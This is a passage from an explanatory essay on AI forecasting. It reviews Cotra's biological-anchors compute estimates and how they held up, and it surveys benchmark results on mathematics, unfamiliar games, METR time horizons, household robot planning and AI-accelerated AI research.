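A company that could afford to run a brain-sized model might therefore be very far from affording to train one.

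### Cotra's anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) first estimates how much training compute a "transformative" model would take with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody would be able to pay for it. A model is transformative if its copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as AGI, and such a model doesn't need a body.

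Cotra had no transformative model to measure, so she used six comparisons with biology as a guide. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI. The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each comparison is the right one.

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
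| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learning from episodes of 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with one parameter per byte of human DNA | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Episodes of 1,000 seconds to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

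The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra calculates them as

training compute = F × H × N.

F is the computation needed for one second of thinking. She starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and allows ten times more because human designs are less efficient, which gives 10^16. N is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. She puts the parameters at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

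The effective horizon length, H, is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. (It differs from the time horizon that researchers use to test finished models.) H is her largest source of uncertainty. A program's prediction of the next word can be checked within a second, but the results of learning to run a company might take a year to judge, and each example would then take about thirty million times as much computation.

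Nobody knew which of these cases applied to the abilities that matter. Karnofsky illustrates the argument for short horizons with essay writing. A model that has practised writing one good next sentence a million times can write a long essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. But if planning or learning a trade can't be split into short steps like this, the model needs to train on a great many long episodes.

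For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems have ever done. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and computed at 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying that rate by 10^21 animals alive at any time and about 10^16 seconds gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. She thought it very likely that this much or less would be enough, because engineers can improve on natural selection.

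The genome anchor implies less training computation because human DNA holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra tested the anchor on a hypothetical program that learns new video games as well as a person does, which she supposed might take a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain. The mouse genome is about as large as ours, so if the genome sets the number of parameters, training such a model should have cost only a couple of million dollars in 2020. Despite various attempts, nobody had built a program that could learn complex new skills like this in a few minutes, and she counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

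The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 10^20, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique from 2022. An estimate this wide can't give a date unless the amount of computation people can afford grows very quickly.

### One human lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the closest to the popular argument from supercomputers, and the arithmetic is easy to check. A person takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does

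10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

in that time. LineShine, at its Linpack speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, would do as much in about 455,000 seconds, or a little over five days.

AI companies have already passed this amount. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 (released in 2023) and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4 (released in 2025). These equal 20 and 500 human lifetimes of computing. LineShine would need more than three months to train GPT-4 and about seven years to train Grok 4, or two years for Grok 4 at LineShine's mixed-precision speed.

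Neither model could do everything a well-educated person can do with their mind, so a lifetime's worth of arithmetic is not enough with the methods used to build them. A higher figure for the brain changes little. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A lack of arithmetic could explain the shortfall on its own only if the brain performs more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

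If Carlsmith's estimate is right, children learn with 10^24 FLOP, so the comparison does not show that human-level ability must take more computation than that. The comparison also favors children in one respect. Evolution may have given babies a sense of faces, objects and the structure of language before they start to learn, and the lifetime figure leaves out the computation that required.

Cotra raised the 10^24 figure about a thousandfold, to 10^27, rather than treating it as a forecast, and called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary. Her best evidence for it was that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read at normal speed. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes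 of experience. Cotra also cited an informal comparison of human technology with nature, in which manufacturing an artefact tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as its natural counterpart.

Cotra then lowered the probability that a transformative model would be cheap to train. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and roughly a million dollars, and she reasoned that if a transformative model cost that little, some company would already have trained one. So she ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted values up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to about 10^28. Epoch AI's summary gives 10^27 as the result of the brain figures alone, which can mislead readers because that figure already includes the thousandfold increase.

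By her adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP, Grok 4 had about a twentieth of the necessary training compute. But that figure was for training with 2020 methods, and xAI had 2025 methods. The most important question in the forecast turned out to be how much better the newer methods were.

### From a training cost to a date

Cotra projected three trends to turn an estimate of the computation needed into a date. According to Epoch AI, she expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given ability every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

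Together these make the largest affordable training run about 2.4 times more effective each year. The resulting forecast was a 10% chance that somebody could afford to train a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the 50% date to 2050. She thought the forecast was probably too high for the first few years, when data or regulation might cause delays, and too low for late in the century, when researchers would probably have found another way.

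Her model's starting assumptions about hardware were very accurate. It assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Grok 4's training is estimated to have used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The blogger Scott Alexander checked the rest in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using a report card that John Crox had drawn up in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computation. Her small error was leaving out that companies were letting training runs last longer. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, so each FLOP did three times as much as the year before.

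Over ten years the difference is enormous:

- At 30% a year, 1.3^10 ≈ 14-fold.
- At 200% a year, 3^10 ≈ 59,000-fold.

The ratio between them is about 4,300, which is larger than the thousandfold increase that Cotra first applied to the lifetime figure.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained successive programs until each matched AlexNet, a program from 2012, and recorded how much computation that took. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward a transformative model would be slower than progress on a narrow, popular test, so she assumed a slower rate. Progress toward a transformative model turned out to be faster than progress on the test. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already made most of the savings there, while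 the hardest tasks still left a lot of room for improvement.

Choosing one old test as a guide caused more of the error than her cautious adjustment did. Even if she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, ten years of progress would have come to about 180-fold, still hundreds of times too low. She had warned readers that she had done very little research on this part and had spent the least time on it.

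A rough calculation shows how much this one number affects the date. With 30% progress a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 is worth about 2 × 10^27 in 2020 terms. It would then take until about 2044, at 2.4-fold a year, for the largest training run to reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. With 200% progress, Grok 4 is worth about 1.2 × 10^29. Total growth has been about 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from physical computation and threefold from algorithms, and at that rate the largest run gets there around 2030. (Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the total growth that Cotra expected, which is higher than her long-run assumptions imply.)

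In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's forecast to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the middle date from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's more elaborate model and got the same date, 2030.

The faster rate is also evidence against the lifetime anchor. If Grok 4 was worth 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, it had twelve times the adjusted lifetime median and still did not transform the world. This doesn't refute the lifetime hypothesis, because Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher compute requirements even under it, but the 5% weight she gave it now looks high. Alternatively, the threefold rate may overstate progress, because a method that reduces the compute a model needs to predict text may help much less with a task that takes months.

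Alexander's verdict that the forecast was about twenty years late is based on comparing Cotra's date with what other forecasters now expect, because no transformative model exists yet. He describes the match with 2030 as fitting "the current vibes". Events since 2020 have tested her assumptions about money, chips and algorithms, but they have hardly tested her assumption about how much computation is enough for a transformative model, and everything after 10^29 FLOP still depends on that assumption.

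### Whether biology is any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced systems to be extremely dangerous, rejected the method altogether in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He thought Moravec had made the same mistake, because even if Moravec was right about the biology, he didn't know that people could get intelligence from a certain amount of computation.

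Yudkowsky also expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, for example, but many people could in 1920. As Alexander reconstructs the argument, AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because researchers, seeing that it would probably take until the 2050s, looked for a better method and found one sooner.

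In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky replied that the report does not depend on deep learning staying dominant. The report estimates when one expensive, brute-force route will become affordable. By then somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the date works as a soft upper limit. He also judged Moravec less harshly. In 1988 Moravec had expected human-level machines between 2010 and 2020, which was too early, but Karnofsky thought this much better than the common view that such machines were not close.

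The reply holds only if the brute-force route would eventually work, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, which counts against him, but he was talking about the training methods of the time, and developers have since changed them. Karnofsky's reading has held up better than the headline date. If AI arrives in the 2030s, an upper limit around 2050 will have been correct, though it would have been a poor guide for anyone deciding in 2020 how quickly to prepare.

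Alexander took a middle position. Yudkowsky's new method had not appeared, and AI had advanced through larger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra expected. The strange anchors had little effect on the forecast because the very high and very low ones cancel out. A forecast based only on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the full forecast.

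A critic who sided with Yudkowsky rejected Alexander's defence in 2026. The evolution anchor rests largely on the nervous systems of worms, which have no obvious bearing on how much computation it takes to train an AI. The critic argued that if a method produces one clearly irrelevant anchor, its more sensible-looking anchors are suspect too, and averaging them only hides the problem. Combining rough estimates works well when each is within about a factor of two of the truth, but not when one of them estimates the wrong quantity.

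This is a fair objection to the thresholds in Cotra's table, but a weaker one to her projections of price and spending, which don't depend on worms and were accurate.

The critic also thought that Alexander had overlooked a change of method. Since 2024, developers have let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more computation when the model runs. By one outside estimate, GPT-5 took little more than twice the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Ability had therefore risen without the expected rise in training compute. Alexander knew about this change but considered it small on a scale of twelve powers of ten. He is probably right for a forecast that runs to 2100, but a method that saves even two years matters for a claim about the next ten.

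### How long scaling can continue

The case for more scaling rests mainly on past results. Researchers have found that a model's ability to predict new examples varies regularly with the computation and data used to train it. These relationships are called scaling laws, and in early 2026 Alexander judged that they had mostly held. Companies have acted on them by training models with more computation. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles figures from Epoch AI and others, reports that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024 and about fivefold a year since 2020, somewhat faster than the rate in Alexander's comparison. It lists more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025.

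A scaling law predicts a model's score at the task it trains on, but not which new abilities will come with a better score or whether the remaining mistakes are the ones that matter. Extrapolating from the record to human-level ability therefore relies on a second, less regular pattern, in which better prediction has so far usually brought more useful skills.

Data may run short before computation does. According to the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032. That is a thousand times what GPT-3 trained on. If those dates are right, the easiest source of training data will run out within the ten years that the popular argument covers.

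Developers can get more data by letting models attempt problems and grading the results. This works best when a computer can grade an attempt in seconds, as it can for many programs and mathematical proofs. It is much harder for a task such as managing a research project, where one attempt takes months and experts may disagree about whether it went well. This is Cotra's horizon problem, and more chips do not solve it. Karnofsky says the biological anchors might give too early a date because developers may find it prohibitively difficult to set up a trial-and-error process with enough tries at the task that matters. Simulations can speed up the tries if someone can write one that is close enough to the real work.

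Cost sets a clearer limit. The Longterm Wiki reports a projection that the most expensive training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Spending has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would take it from $1 billion in 2027 to about $16 billion in 2030, $240 billion in 2033 and $610 billion in 2034. Cotra's ceiling is 1% of the largest economy, or roughly $300 billion for the United States today. A government or a very rich company might exceed that, but it could not keep increasing its spending 2.5-fold a year for many years. After that, growth in computing power would depend mostly on cheaper chips, which Cotra assumes provide about 1.3-fold a year.

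A slowdown in computation could also slow down the algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is a model's ability, C is its training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to it. If E's growth rate halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

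If growth in physical computation for both training and experiments slows from 3.6-fold a year to 1.3-fold, algorithmic progress slows in the long run from threefold a year to about 1.25-fold. Effective compute then grows about 1.6-fold a year, down from about elevenfold.

This is close to the production function that Hanson asked for in 1998, but it has no term for researchers. The 2025 paper leaves them out because it assumes that computation, not labour, is the main bottleneck, and it notes that this also simplifies the mathematics. Moravec would have agreed with the assumption, but his lottery tickets are an argument against it. If AI systems take over much of the research, as in Davidson's model, the supply of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and algorithms might keep improving after spending levels off. If they don't, a forecast of superhuman machines by 2036 can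 be based on only seven or eight more years of growth at the recent pace.

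## How AI systems now compare with people at reasoning and planning

More training compute strengthens the case for superhuman robots within a decade only if it produces abilities that rival people's. By late 2026, AI systems were better than nearly everyone at some kinds of problems whose answers a computer can check. They were much weaker at judging which problems deserve attention, and the models that researchers had tested on long household tasks usually failed to finish them.

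### Mathematics, unfamiliar games and a combined index

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, and consists of research-level problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% and afterwards solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, because its problems could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

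The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. The errors can't explain most of the rise, though, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

If it holds up, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic produced with Claude is stronger evidence of reasoning ability than any exam. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

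The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns without the kind of written examples that mathematics has accumulated over centuries. The test puts a player in a small game-like world with no instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of these worlds. In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation treats this as the figure for like-for-like comparison.

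On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in another harness, which had features designed by OpenAI for managing the record of a long session. The model was the same, so its lower score in the standard harness was probably due largely to the lack of a good record of what it had already seen and tried. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praised how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments. The foundation did not claim that Astra is an AGI.

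Because a single test stops distinguishing between AI systems once their scores approach the maximum, Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

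Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in ECI has come with a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every four months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The task lengths come from METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. As METR explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task in a large set, most of them in software. They then have the AI system attempt the tasks and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length:

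P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/b)

A model's 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Length is only one of the things that make a task hard, so a model fails some ten-minute tasks and completes some ten-hour ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Those figures imply that the curve's slope, b, is about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds.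 These last two figures are only illustrative, since measuring a 99% success rate would take far more tasks, but they show that a 50% horizon of several hours implies little about how dependably a model works.

The longest estimates are unreliable because METR ran short of tasks that the best models could not do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The times people take to do the tasks were also uncertain. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, METR was calling all measurements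 above 16 hours unreliable.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the test had reached its limit only at the 50% success level. He points out that the same tasks could still measure plenty of further progress if METR required 80% or 95% success, and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems. The objection is sound. By Naam's account, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours.

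METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 work weeks, so going from week-long to year-long tasks would take between five and six doublings. If the trend continued, models would reach year-long tasks around the middle of 2028, though only for the kinds of tasks that METR can set and score.

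Those tasks differ from most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer scores every task, nobody else is involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Horizons are much shorter for real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates from company data that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague requests and broken tools. Horizons projected from the ECI are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

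Part of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. METR's trend is therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly, but a poor guide to how long they can do real work unsupervised.

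### Why long plans fail

Finishing a long job takes more than good reasoning at each step. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own, has to keep track of its goal while it works on the details. It has to keep track of how the world changes, including changes it did not cause. It also has to notice its own errors and recover from them.

Simple arithmetic shows why recovery matters so much. Suppose that each step succeeds 99% of the time, that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the job. The chance of completing 100 steps is then

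0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

For 500 steps it is less than 1%. Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm. Only the remaining errors count, so the chance of completing n steps becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^n.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

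Repairing 90% of errors helps as much as making each step ten times less likely to go wrong. So a fairly error-prone agent that checks its work well can finish a long job that a more accurate agent may fail to finish if it never checks.

An agent can't recover from every error. If one error in ten does permanent damage, such as breaking a glass, the agent can repair at most 90% of them. A model that checks its own work may also overlook the same thing twice, and false alarms waste time. Errors are easier to undo in programming than in robotics, because programmers can restore an earlier version of a file and run the tests again.

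Real failures are also less regular than the formula assumes. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR found 27 minutes. This suggests that some tasks, including short ones, contain an obstacle that the model can hardly ever get past, even with more attempts.

### Two tests with simulated household robots

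*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) presents LongAct, a benchmark that tests planning in simulated houses with 300 tasks averaging nine goals each. In one task, the robot has to set up a study by putting a laptop and a mug of writing utensils on the bedroom desk, bringing coffee and turning on the lamp. The test leaves out most of the difficulty of having a body, because the simulator gives the robot the distance and outline of everything it sees, and the robot grasps objects on command.

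The best AI result came from GPT-5 inside a system called HoloMind, which divides the job into goals and keeps a map of the objects it has detected. After each step, a component called the Critic checks for mistakes and determines whether the system should continue, adjust or make a new plan. GPT-5 met 59.0% of the goals this way but completed only 16.0% of the full tasks. A person steering the same simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse met 92.9% of the goals and completed 66.7% of the tasks.

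If the robot had an independent 59% chance of meeting each of nine goals, it would complete the full task less than 1% of the time. It actually succeeded 16% of the time, which suggests that failures are concentrated in the harder tasks. With GPT-5, the robot also used about 1,980 steps to move around, while the person needed 376.

Zhu and colleagues also measured what error correction contributes, using Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On its own, the model met 6.1% of the goals and finished no tasks. Inside HoloMind, it met 51.2% of the goals and finished 15.0% of the tasks. When the researchers removed only the Critic, these figures fell to 29.2% and 6.5%, and the number of steps spent handling objects rose from 29 to 222. Removing the memory of past actions made the robot walk further but hardly changed how many goals it met.

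*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests planning when a robot's information is wrong. The researchers set seven household tasks in a simulator. In some runs the robot remembered correctly where things were, and in others its memory was incomplete or out of date. The researchers also hid objects in cupboards, removed them, replaced them with acceptable substitutes or added irrelevant ones. They tried 90 combinations five times with each of three planning methods, for a total of 1,350 runs.

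ReAct, the simplest of the three methods, chooses one action, checks the result and chooses the next. It completed 45.3% of the tasks and met 71.7% of the individual requirements. VLM-TAMP, which passes intermediate goals to a conventional planning program, completed 32% of the tasks, and Tru-POMDP, which keeps a weighted list of guesses about where things are, completed 33%. More elaborate planning did not help in this test, though the result applies only to the team's own adaptations of the three methods.

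The errors are closely related to what a long plan requires. ReAct tried an action too early in 46.0% of runs, for example picking up an object before going to it. It put an object in the wrong place in 29.3% of runs and left out a required action in 20.4%. When an object was missing from the house, ReAct sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched. VLM-TAMP sometimes finished its list of intermediate goals and stopped before the task was complete.

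Both teams used models that OpenAI has since surpassed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025. All three planning methods in the October study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which the researchers chose as a compromise between accuracy, cost and speed. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, or GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 18 November. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a low score can go out of date. The household results are good evidence about the kinds of mistakes language models make in long tasks, but weak evidence about how often the newest models make them.

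### AI systems that do AI research

The fastest way to surpass human ability might be to have AI systems improve AI. Most AI research takes place on computers, so it doesn't need robots. If AI systems did more of this research, better models would arrive sooner and could do still more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

The companies report rapid progress in this direction. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

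OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute or how much of its staff they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the staff.

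The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal data from August to October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

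Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

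If AI tools make research twice as fast and then stop improving, progress continues at twice the old rate but does not keep accelerating. Acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in ability speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain, without the company adding people or computers.

METR's estimate of the acceleration drops from 1.9 for Anthropic to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With other reasonable choices of method, the estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR acknowledges that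 progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for training GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

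An earlier METR experiment compared the cost of improvements made by AI agents and by people. In a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5% when METR gave each agent up to $10,000. People could have achieved about 4% for the same money. Both models are now out of date, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

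Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, with good reason. In METR's 2025 trial, summarized in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial shows only that such estimates can be badly wrong.

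The employees' estimates could also be correct without contradicting METR. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Making half of the work 12 times faster speeds up the whole only about 1.8 times. The slow half then sets the pace, and at present much of that half consists of choosing ideas, planning experiments and judging results.

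The evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating, but that the acceleration still depends on human ideas and growing budgets. It does not show that self-sustaining acceleration is far off. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders may be late to notice if the acceleration becomes self-sustaining.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next piece of a text. LeCun has argued that each piece brings a small risk of an error that the model can't recover from, so the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

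He also argues that text leaves out most of what children learn by watching and handling things. He thinks planning requires a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can compare them before it acts. The strongest form of the objection is that a model that has only learned to continue texts could sound competent about nearly everything and still fail whenever the situation departs from what people have written down.

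The argument that errors grow over a long chain of reasoning has held up poorly. Current models write long chains of reasoning in which they find some of their mistakes and backtrack, and a proof checker can catch many of the rest. A 76,000-line proof would be practically impossible for a system that couldn't correct small errors. Results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the claim that these models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, although its worlds are far simpler than a kitchen.

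Marcus replies that much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, not from larger language models. LongAct supports him to some extent, since the same model achieved 51.2% of the goals with a planner, a memory and a critic, up from 6.1% without them. However, this supports criticism of language models more than criticism of short forecasts, because it hardly matters to a forecast whether a language model surpasses people alone or with such tools.

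Cotra's horizon problem is the better argument against current methods. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, has improved models at mathematics and programming but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on work of this kind in METR's November tests. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

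Whether software is on course to surpass people in general therefore depends mostly on how far skill at checkable work carries over to other work. Performance on checkable work has improved steeply for years, but there is hardly any trend to extrapolate for judgment, and the people closest to the work disagree about how long humans will keep their advantage there. In comments to the company, one OpenAI researcher expressed no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

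These results largely do not test LeCun's argument about the physical world, because mathematics and software need no body, and the simulations gave the robots the outlines of objects and a perfect grip.

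## Why strong reasoning does not by itself control a robot

To control a robot, software has to turn sensor measurements into movements quickly enough to keep the robot from falling and precisely enough to handle objects. Language models do this poorly on their own, so most robots use smaller, specialized programs for it.

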